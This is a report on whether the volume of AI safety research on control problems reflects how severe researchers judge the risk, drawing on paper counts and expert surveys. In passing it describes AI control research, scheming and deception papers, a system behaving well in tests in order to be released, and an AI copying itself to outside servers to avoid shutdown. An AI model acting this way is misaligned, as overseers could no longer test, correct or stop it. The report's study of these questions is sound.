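# Does the attention AI safety researchers give to control problems show how serious they think the risk is?

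## What the question means

AI safety is the study of how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Much of its literature is about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Readers of this literature often conclude that the researchers who write about loss of control expect it to happen. Some also conclude that the danger must be grave because so many capable people spend their careers on it.

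In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what powerful AI could achieve, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that people sometimes take him for a "doomer" because he talks so much about risk and his company does a lot of research on reducing it. He rejects the label, and says one of his main reasons for focusing on the risks is that they are the only thing between humanity and a very good future. He turned to the dangers in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he remained optimistic, provided that governments and AI leaders spoke candidly and took the threats more seriously. The head of a company that sells AI has reasons to sound hopeful, so his statements are weak evidence of his private forecast. Still, they contradict what readers infer from his choice of subject, and anyone who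 keeps that inference has to argue that he is insincere.

Readers who reason this way are making up to three claims at once:

- a description: a large amount of work goes to control problems;
- a claim about belief: the work shows what its authors think of the risk;
- a claim about evidence: the amount of work tells an outsider how severe the risk is.

Any of these can be true while the other two are false. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, helps show how this could happen with the description. He grants that nobody has solved the control problem, which is roughly the problem of getting a highly capable AI to do what its makers intend. But he argues that progress in AI will itself bring the solution, that there is no need to delay, and that a superintelligence hostile to humans is very improbable. If a hundred philosophers wrote articles like his, a large amount of work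 would be going to the control problem, but the philosophers would not be alarmed, and the number of articles would be a poor guide to the danger.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a philosopher's book about machines that far outperform people, opens with a fable in which serious concern about a risk leads to little research. A flock of sparrows decides to find an owl egg and raise the owl as a helper. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, but the flock has already left to look for an egg. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, constantly afraid that the others will come back too soon. Their work shows that they take the risk seriously, but someone who judged the danger by the number of birds working on it would probably conclude that owls were harmless.

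The evidence claim can also be true on its own, if something other than the researchers' opinions makes the amount of work depend on the danger. For example, a regulator might receive every report of an AI system evading its operators and fund research strictly in proportion to the number and seriousness of those reports. The programme could be tiny compared with the rest of AI research, and its contract engineers could have no opinion about the danger and be just as happy working on something else. Someone outside the programme who knew the funding rule could still infer from a growing budget that the danger was growing.

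"What its authors think of the risk" can also mean several things. A researcher may think a disaster is likely, or that it is unlikely but worth preventing, or that it is far off but will take a long time to prepare for. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, Brundage criticizes newspaper pieces that tried to rebut Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who both admired the book, by listing things AI could not yet do. Brundage reads Bostrom as arguing that keeping superintelligent machines safe is hard enough to justify starting decades ahead. The critics mistook this for a claim that such machines were close.

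### From promise to danger

Early discussion of advanced AI put less emphasis on danger. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any person designs a still cleverer one, and so on. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, traces two lines of thought from there, one pessimistic and one optimistic. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the human race might physically die out. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005, expected humans to flourish. He dated the singularity to 2045 and predicted 20,000 years' worth of technological progress within the 21st century. Even Eliezer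 Yudkowsky, later among the best-known people warning about AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, citing the enormous good it could do.

The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gradually stopped trying to build such a system and turned to the dangers, though Burden cannot say exactly when. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk still called AI a "positive and negative factor" in its title, but its main concern was catastrophe. Bostrom's 2014 book then brought the subject to a wide public, with a chapter arguing that existential catastrophe is a plausible default result of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom states this belief directly, so nobody has to infer it from his choice of topic, and he also says that extremely good outcomes have a significant chance. Part of the shift may have had little to do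 with forecasts. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a forum post, suggests that Yudkowsky decided in the early mailing-list days to keep life after the singularity out of the discussion, because it would waste time on political quarrels while the control problem was more urgent. If this one person's reconstruction is right, the silence about benefits began partly as a decision about what to discuss first.

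### Two senses of "control"

Bostrom describes the control problem as "the problem of how to control what the superintelligence would do". His ninth chapter starts from a problem familiar to economists. A hired agent may serve his own interests instead of his employer's, and he usually knows things that the employer does not. A summary of the chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who pays someone to view houses and cannot tell how many he really viewed. An AI project faces this problem twice. Its sponsors must get human engineers to act in the sponsors' interest, which background checks and audits help with, and the engineers must then get the system to act as they intend.

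Bostrom uses "control problem" only for this relation between the project and its machine, and he thinks that ordinary precautions fail there. Engineers normally test a technology in the laboratory and release it gradually. A machine able to plan could behave well during the tests in order to be released, so passing them would prove little. The makers therefore need a solution before the system becomes superintelligent. Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the system can do (isolation, slow hardware, tripwires that shut it down at signs of danger), and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

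Read strictly, his term applies only to superintelligence. A commenter on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, an online discussion of terminology, points out that on that reading either nobody does control research today, or the people who say they do are assuming that work on present systems will carry over to superintelligence. This report avoids the dilemma by using the broad sense, in which the control problem is the problem of ensuring that any highly capable AI does what its makers intend. This problem includes alignment, the effort to give AI systems the right aims.

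AI control is a narrower and later research area. *AI Control*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its goal as getting useful work out of AI agents (systems that act by themselves and do more than answer questions) even when those agents deliberately try to misbehave. Alignment tries to keep them from attempting to misbehave. A paper on AI control thus starts by supposing that the system may have bad aims, much as a bank might design a vault to be secure against its own staff. This supposition is a condition of the design, not an estimate of how likely bad aims are.

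In older texts, "AI control" can mean roughly what "alignment" means now. The same commenter once used it to mean getting an AI to try to do what you want, and switched to "alignment" in 2017, after people at MIRI proposed that word as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem. AISafety.info's glossary *What are the differences between AI safety, AI alignment, AI control* also records "AI control" as a former near-synonym for alignment. Anyone who counts papers by searching for "AI control" will mix the old meaning with the new one.

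"Loss of control" is also loosely defined. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively ceding control to machines and machines actively undermining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that most discussion concerns takeover by capable AI systems with bad aims, and that writers often leave "control" undefined. A study of offices that gradually hand their decisions to software would count under the Singapore definition but not under the takeover one. The size of the literature, and therefore whether the description is true, depends partly on which definition is used.

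### Terms for comparing problems

The severity of a risk is how likely the harm is, combined with how bad it would be, so an improbable catastrophe can be more severe than a frequent nuisance. Some official documents use "severity" for the size of the harm alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, calls loss of control a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity. If severity includes likelihood, uncertainty about the likelihood makes the severity uncertain too.

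A research share is the fraction of papers, people, money or computing power that goes to a problem. These fractions can differ for the same problem. For example, a topic that requires training large models can use a lot of computing power but produce few papers. The share also depends on the total it is measured against, since a topic may account for half of all safety papers but only a small fraction of AI research.

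Tractability is how much progress a given amount of extra work would bring. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to what it merits, so a problem with a thousand researchers can still be neglected if it deserves ten thousand. Marginal value is the good that one more unit of work would do, given the work already under way. The first person to examine a problem may find errors everyone had overlooked, while the five-hundredth mostly checks colleagues' work.

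A researcher's choice of topic can differ from their ranking of dangers because it may also depend on marginal value, the difference their own work would make. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible may pass over the most severe problem because hundreds of people already work on it, or because nobody knows how to make progress, and choose a smaller one where a year's work would change something. Two researchers who agree on how severe each problem is can also end up in different fields because their skills differ.

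### Whose attention

The three claims also change depending on which people they are about. The AI safety community consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose declared purpose is to reduce severe harm from advanced AI. People usually join because they are concerned about the risk, so a member's paper on loss of control adds little evidence of concern beyond their membership. Outsiders also overestimate how much membership reveals about a person's view of the risk. *Alignment and safety, part one*, by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, describes a community of people concerned that AI *might* destroy the world. That description fits someone who puts the chance at one in fifty as well as someone who puts it at nine in ten.

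Safety staff at AI companies overlap with this community, but they also work on what their employers need. A company with a public chatbot has to find out how users might abuse it and build safeguards, whatever its engineers think about human extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies safety papers by topic, links the growth of such work to the arrival of chat models. Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. These figures count publications, not jobs, so they are only indirect evidence about company staff. They do show a large change in what safety researchers study, which can be explained without assuming that researchers changed their minds about catastrophe.

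Unlike AI safety researchers, most machine-learning researchers did not enter the field out of worry about AI, and many do capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. If a large share of them turned to control problems without new money or a product to explain the move, an outsider would have better reason to take notice than if people who were already worried did the same. If only a small share worked on these problems, the reason would be harder to determine. The rest may have weighed the risk and found it slight, may never have considered it, or may think it real and leave it to others.

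The groups are easy to confuse because they share a label. *Alignment and safety, part one* argues that around 2015, people worried about extinction widened the term "AI safety" to include topics such as preventing self-driving car crashes, partly to make their own subject respectable. The author recalls that Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher. Another researcher recently told the author that he worked on alignment and did none of "that crazy safety stuff". A count of safety papers would group all three men's work together.

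## How much published research is about safety

Anyone can check the claim that a large amount of work goes to control problems, because papers and their abstracts are public. In 2026 a team classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences, and counted 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

A language model used only the title and abstract to sort each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. AI safety here means work on the most advanced systems and on systems with the wrong aims. The model then assigned each safety paper one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to it. The team published the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that readers can find and report mistakes.

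| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety's share of papers is more informative than the count because the conferences grew so fast. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a subject with a constant share would have produced about ten times as many papers at the end of that decade. Safety's share rose about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026. But the 2019 share is based on only nine papers, and if the model missed another nine that year, the true rise was half as large. The numbers for the increase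 from 2023 to 2024 are more reliable. The number of accepted papers grew by about a third, while the number of safety papers more than tripled.

A second count produced nearly the same curve. *Whose Safety?* covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three, for 2020 to 2025. It puts safety's share at 0.5% in 2020 and 6.4% in 2025, when safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. But the two counts could easily share the same mistakes, because both used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to sort papers into similar categories, and many of the papers were the same.

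*Whose Safety?* includes some checks on this kind of sorting. A model from a different family repeated the work on a sample, and the two models agreed in 98% of cases on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. They agreed less often, in 85% of cases, on whether the concern was central enough for the paper to count. Most papers pass this second test, so even two careless sorters would agree much of the time. One of the researchers then judged 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the original label in 96 cases. The count also depends heavily on how strict the test is. The first, lenient pass marked 3,172 papers as safety and the second confirmed 2,182, so stopping after the first pass would have made the count 45% larger.

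### What the safety papers study

Interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the three-conference count, with 657 papers. Alignment training, meant to instil the intended behaviour, has 457. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail, has 298, and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Safeguards have 199, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check, has 164. Together these six subjects make up 89% of the safety papers.

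The subjects closest to the popular picture of a machine escaping its makers have some of the fewest papers. There are 34 on scheming and deception, nine on AI control in the narrow sense, and five on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait so they can study it. Another three cover biorisk, the danger that AI helps someone cause a biological disaster.

*Whose Safety?* reports a similar pattern. Of the 2,182 papers it sorted, two are about control and one is about biorisk. Adding papers on scheming and tests for dangerous capabilities brings the total to 28, and *Whose Safety?* remarks that the catastrophic risks the field cites when making its case to the public are almost absent from its peer-reviewed work. This is strong evidence against the picture of safety research as thousands of people writing about takeover. But the total depends heavily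 on the sorting method, which gives each paper one main subject. An interpretability paper meant to catch models lying counts only as interpretability.

Counts for small categories also vary between surveys. The three-conference count has 55 papers testing for dangerous capabilities, while *Whose Safety?* has 11, even though it covers more conferences. Part of the gap may come from the years covered, since only the three-conference count includes 2019 and part of 2026. *Whose Safety?* also leaves out the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers might well publish such tests.

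The two counts even differ on which area of safety research was largest. In the three-conference data, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, interpretability and related work already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020. A likely reason is that *Whose Safety?* classifies robustness work on narrow image-recognition models as reliability rather than safety. There were only a few dozen safety papers a year at that time, so classifying one kind of paper differently was enough to change which area was largest.

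### What the conferences leave out

The three-conference count omits workshop papers, preprints (papers that researchers post online without peer review), reports and forum posts, and its makers acknowledge that a large part of safety research appears in those places. As a result, the count makes the literature on AI control look much smaller than it is. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a review of technical safety work, lists 22 papers on control, more than twice as many as the three conferences accepted in almost eight years.

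Including preprints might not raise safety's share, because capabilities researchers post preprints too. It would probably change the mix of safety subjects more than safety's overall share, by adding areas whose researchers prefer to publish quickly or write mainly for each other.

The data also leave out rejected papers. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions, and the data don't show whether safety papers are accepted more or less often than others. Safety's share of accepted papers would understate how much safety work people are doing if reviewers reject more of these papers because they are harder to judge, and overstate it if reviewers favor them because the topic has become fashionable.

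The 2026 figure will probably change only a little once NeurIPS has taken place, since safety's share has been similar at all three conferences. A larger uncertainty is how many of the 2,328 papers have any bearing on catastrophe. The team considered scoring each paper for this but decided against it because it found that language models judge it poorly and that human judgements can contradict each other. The count therefore includes some papers on narrow topics that are only loosely connected to severe harm.

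### Why Georgetown found 2%

An older and much lower figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that researchers released about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the total for those years at about 1.2 million articles. These rounded numbers give a share of 2.5%, so the 2% is approximate.

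ETO searched far more widely than a few selective conferences. It included AI articles from anywhere in the world with an English title or abstract. Nearly a third were about computer vision and another 15% about robotics. Most of that research appears outside the three conferences, in venues where safety may have drawn less interest.

ETO also used a wider definition. It counts research that helps AI systems do their intended job with "minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use, which includes work on alignment, but also on explainability, bias, and image classifiers that make errors on noisy photographs. But it excludes research on indirect effects, and ETO gives the example of an article about how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government. Some definitions of loss of control include people gradually handing their decisions over to machines, but ETO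 would probably exclude a study of this for the same reason.

ETO's wider definition should produce a larger share, and it does in the years both sources cover. From 2019 to 2022, 114 of the 16,042 papers accepted by the three conferences were about safety. That is 0.7%, about a third of ETO's figure. The 8.3% is from 2026, so most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing different years.

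ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and still put their share of AI research at about 2%. The number of safety articles a year roughly quadrupled over that period, but from a small base, and AI research as a whole was growing too. ETO's newest tables, for 2019 to 2024, break safety articles down by country, university and company. They list 11,829 articles by authors at American organisations, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles altogether. ETO does not compare that total with AI research as a whole, so the 2% figure covers only the period up to 2023, just before the steepest growth at the conferences.

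The 2% figure is an average across countries that differed widely. Semafor, which reported it in April 2024, added that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 and 1% of those from China.

An earlier Georgetown study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), shows how much of this older literature was about everyday failures. Toner and Acharya grouped papers by the papers they cited and looked for groups concerned with robustness, interpretability or reward learning, which is about teaching a system what its goal should be. They found eight groups containing 15,197 papers. The largest, with 4,406, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as a picture of a school bus altered imperceptibly so that a classifier labels it an ostrich. That group alone is nearly twice the size of the whole safety class in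 the 2026 conference count. Toner and Acharya call their work exploratory and warn that every group contains some papers that are not about safety.

### What companies publish

Safety makes up a larger share of research on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They classed 1,178 of the papers, or 12%, as safety and reliability research. When they divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the share was 16% for the companies and 12% for the universities.

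The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and the study found that work on ethics and bias now came only from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for risks that arise once people are using a product, such as misinformation, persuasion, and errors in medicine or finance. Only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI mentioned any of these risks, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. The companies had about eight papers on misinformation, and the universities had 53. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, so these totals are probably too low, but the search would have to have missed a great many company papers for these risks to be a large part of the companies' research.

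The category of alignment is too broad for this to show that companies worry about rogue machines and neglect ordinary harms. Strauss and colleagues define it to include making AI systems functional and helpful to their users, as well as work on deception and power-seeking. A paper on getting a chatbot to follow instructions would therefore count as alignment.

The share of a company's own output that goes to safety is harder to measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimated it for three companies from 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publication index. A language model rated how likely each item was to be about safety from its title alone, and the author fitted a curve to each company's results. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, which has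 the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The margins of error overlapped or nearly did, and the author cautioned that a blog post at one company may represent a very different amount of work from a paper at another.

Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised objections more serious than its sample size. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the study had not searched. The author agreed and said a second version would have to include that blog. Until then, the fall the study found at Anthropic may only mean that its safety researchers now post elsewhere.

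Another reader objected that the main companies hardly ever publish research that makes their best models more capable, though many still publish safety work. A company could have 50 people working on safety and 1,000 on its next model, and an outsider who counted its publications might see mostly safety work. Google DeepMind, however, also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its main language models, which makes safety look like a smaller part of what it does. When the author asked whether better public data would help, the reader replied that only figures from inside the companies could answer the question.

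Strauss and colleagues found some evidence for part of this objection. Several of the institutions they studied published fewer generative-AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If companies withhold capability research before safety research, safety's share of their publications will rise even if the work their researchers do stays the same. The 16% is therefore a poor guide to how the companies' researchers spend their time.

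### What papers say about promise and harm

These counts don't show whether papers dwell on what AI could achieve or on what could go wrong. The best-known study of what machine-learning papers present as valuable is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report* (2022), they analysed 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that the most common value was performance, which appeared in 87% of those papers. Building on earlier work came second, and generalisation, efficiency and novelty were also common.

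All of these are qualities of a method. A paper can report that a system recognises images more accurately than its predecessors without discussing whether this will make the world better. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), argues that accuracy and efficiency seem neutral but are themselves political. That may be right, but a list headed by performance still contains little about hopes or fears for advanced AI. The optimism in this literature is mostly an implicit assumption that better results are worth having.

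The study covered very influential papers, which may differ from ordinary ones, and it predates the spread of chatbots. Later work has extended the method without exactly repeating it. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) built word lists to detect ten such values automatically and assembled 226,600 papers published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 computer-science venues. The lists worked fairly well when tested on sentences that two people had labelled by hand. *Research Borderlands* (2025), which borrows the same ten values, defines the one about society as the potential of research to bring social change, promote well-being and address problems that communities face. Because that definition is nearly all about benefits, a tool built on it could show how often computer scientists claim a social benefit but would be a poor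 way to measure how often they warn of a danger.

*Whose Safety?* recorded whether each abstract mentioned, even in a single sentence, harm that AI does to people or social groups. Only 11% of safety abstracts did, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Abstracts that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count, so the 11% understates how often safety papers mention danger of some kind. But 37% of the safety papers described no harm of any kind. When safety papers did describe something going wrong, they usually described what the model does, in words such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak".

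So a typical safety abstract is far from predicting disaster. A researcher with no opinion about the dangers of AI could have written more than a third of them. People who infer that safety researchers expect disaster are probably thinking of books, essays and interviews, where authors do argue about the future. These counts exclude those sources.

### How the choice of count changes the answer

The share of the 55,794 conference papers that counts as work on control problems can vary widely with how the term is defined. In its broad sense, the control problem includes alignment, so it covers alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how goal-directed systems reason. Interpretability is harder to classify because researchers may look inside a model to catch it deceiving people or to learn why it confuses two breeds of dog.

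| Subjects counted as control problems | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI control only | 9 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| AI control, scheming and deception, model organisms | 48 | 2% | 0.1% |
| These, with alignment training, scalable oversight and agent foundations | 696 | 30% | 1.2% |
| These, with interpretability | 1,353 | 58% | 2.4% |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |

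Estimates range from 0.02% to 58%, so people can quote them to support either the view that almost nobody works on control or the view that safety researchers are obsessed with it. The figures differ only because they count different things and divide by different totals. The 30% figure is probably the fairest for safety in the broad sense, though it includes a good deal of alignment training done as much to improve products as to reduce risk.

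Researchers can disagree widely about which papers are about safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also sorted conference papers into safety and ethics. Their safety category included robustness, measuring uncertainty, and formal checks that a system meets its specification. *Whose Safety?* found 1,882 of their safety papers in its own collection and compared the labels. Its first pass had classed only 27% of them as safety, with 31% under reliability and 32% under general machine learning. Some were in the last group because they used the vocabulary of safety in another sense. The two projects agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, so sorting papers by subject can work well enough when people agree on what the subject is.

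The share of research that is about safety depends just as much on which papers make up the total. Safety was about 2% of the world's AI articles up to 2023, 8.3% of papers at two selective conferences in 2026, and 12% of papers on generative AI from eleven leading institutions. Each figure may be roughly right for what it measures, but a claim such as "only 2% of AI research is about safety" needs to specify which papers and years it covers. None of these figures measures staff or computing power.

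By every published figure, safety is a minority subject in AI research, though a fast-growing one. Even at the 2026 conferences, more than nine papers in ten were about something else. The impression that researchers write far more about AI escaping control than about what it can do may be accurate for the AI safety community, but it is not accurate for AI research as a whole.

### Who writes the safety papers

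Most of the conference papers on safety do not appear to come from the AI safety community. The team behind the three-conference count listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and searched for their names on each paper's first page and in its acknowledgements. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgement rather than a passing mention. The team retrieved the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers for 2026, and 150 of those (16%) had a link to a name on the list. In 2019, five out of nine papers did.

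The team estimates that its search missed about 10% of affiliations, for instance where authors thanked a mentor deep in an appendix. Correcting for that would still leave more than four papers in five without a link. A missing link also does not prove that the authors are unconcerned. A professor who has worried about AI for twenty years and pays for her research with an ordinary government grant would count as an outsider. The list also includes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose employees may write about safety because it is their job rather than because they are worried.

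With those reservations, the number of linked papers rose from five to 150 between 2019 and 2026, a large increase for a small community, while the number with no traceable link rose from four to 804. The rise in safety's share to 8.3% is therefore mostly the work of people with no visible tie to organisations that exist to prevent severe harm from AI, and it should not be taken as a sign that the community has become more alarmed. Machine-learning researchers in general may have begun to take the danger more seriously, or they may have found chatbots a convenient new thing to attack, repair and explain. The titles and abstracts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

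## How experts rate the risks

Titles and abstracts seldom show how dangerous researchers think AI is, so several teams have asked researchers directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of different dangers, based on ratings of 24 AI risks by 272 experts in 37 countries. The experts gave AI systems that pursue their own goals roughly a one-in-six chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but did not place this risk among the five most severe.

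Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see the group's anonymous answers in between. The panel gave its first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, members read one another's reasons and could revise their ratings. About four in five completed all three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the others, and the extra rounds let people who misread a definition correct themselves.

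Members rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), based on what they expected over the next five years. Someone who put 20 points on the top level was estimating a 20% chance of catastrophe. The average level, weighted by these points, is the mean severity, which reflects both how likely harm is and how large it would be.

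An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to things without a price, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The panel rated every risk twice. In the business-as-usual version, companies and governments do no more about AI risk than they already do. In the other, they take practical, cost-effective measures. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

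| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The order of the five means very little, since the highest and lowest ratings differ by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

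The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level. A risk can reach that level by causing a million deaths, but a wave of cybercrime that cost $100 billion would also qualify, and few people would picture that on hearing the word "catastrophe". Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year. Forecasting tournaments with a stricter definition, in one case 800 million deaths, produced lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030.

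The definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. They also warn against combining the 18 figures into a probability of at least one catastrophe. The panel never estimated that probability, and one crisis could count under several headings.

### Where the control problem ranks

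The entry closest to the control problem is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which Saeri and colleagues shorten to AI misalignment. They report that practical measures would lower its chance of causing a catastrophe by 8 percentage points, to 9%, so the chance under business as usual must be about 17%. That is about the same as for competitive dynamics and clearly higher than for false information, although false information has a higher mean severity than misalignment.

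A risk that is less likely to end in catastrophe can still rank higher by mean rating, because the mean counts every level of harm. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of reaching level 5, the catastrophic level, and otherwise stops at level 3. Its mean is 3.4. Another risk has a 10% chance of reaching level 5, a 45% chance of stopping at level 4 and a 45% chance of stopping at level 3. Its mean is 3.65.

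Misalignment is probably more like the first risk than false information is. Some of the panel doubted that AI systems have goals at all, whereas nobody doubts that AI can spread falsehoods. Others thought misalignment was unlikely to do great harm but could be "rapidly catastrophic" if it did. Saeri and colleagues list misalignment among the risks the experts disagreed about most, because there are no similar past events from which to estimate a probability.

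Misalignment's rank also depends on how the list divides the risks. An AI system that copied itself to outside servers to avoid being shut down would fit under misalignment, but self-copying is also listed as a dangerous capability, and the definition of that risk includes harm from misaligned systems. Some of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities therefore comes from the control problem and some from people misusing AI, and the ratings don't show how much comes from each. A third entry, "Loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people handing important decisions over to machines, which some definitions of loss of control include.

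Everyone on the panel also chose up to three risks that worried them most, this time from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (26.8%), then power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality tied for fourth (21.6%). Misalignment was again outside the top five. The 125 members who had claimed expertise in misalignment may be especially worried about it because they know the subject, but this affects the results less when the whole panel answers.

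Both lists have a horizon of only five years. Someone who expected AI to become capable of seizing power in the late 2030s would have had to rate misalignment low for 2030, even if they considered it the gravest danger of the century. So the study is good evidence that its experts did not see loss of control as the overwhelming near-term risk, but much weaker evidence of how they rank it over a longer period.

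With practical measures in place, five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, while power centralisation and inequality were each at 11%. Misalignment was at 9%. Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure has further to fall, so the drop for misalignment doesn't necessarily mean the experts think it is relatively easy to reduce. The study didn't ask the panel how tractable each risk was, and it left "practical measures" vague, so experts might have imagined very different policies.

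### What researchers say when nobody lists the risks

Ananya Karanam and colleagues at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers by hand. Only 3.4% of answers fell under existential risk, such as rogue AI taking over, and another 4.0% under alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Hype (5.1%) was also a more common worry than existential risk, and 1.0% worried that progress might stall.

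Karanam concludes that researchers' concerns are more varied and more immediate than headlines about extinction suggest. The answers support that, but the team's categories make fears about advanced AI look rarer than they are. Those fears are split among existential risk, alignment, advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together the five categories come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. As a single category, they might have ranked first. But other concerns could be combined in the same way, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

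Researchers look much more worried about extinction when they are asked a closed question, in which they put a number on a named outcome. In 2023 AI Impacts, a project that surveys machine-learning researchers, asked how likely human-level AI was to turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction. The median answer from 2,704 researchers was 5%, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, a collection of interviews from the research organisation FAR.AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, adds that roughly 40% of respondents gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance.

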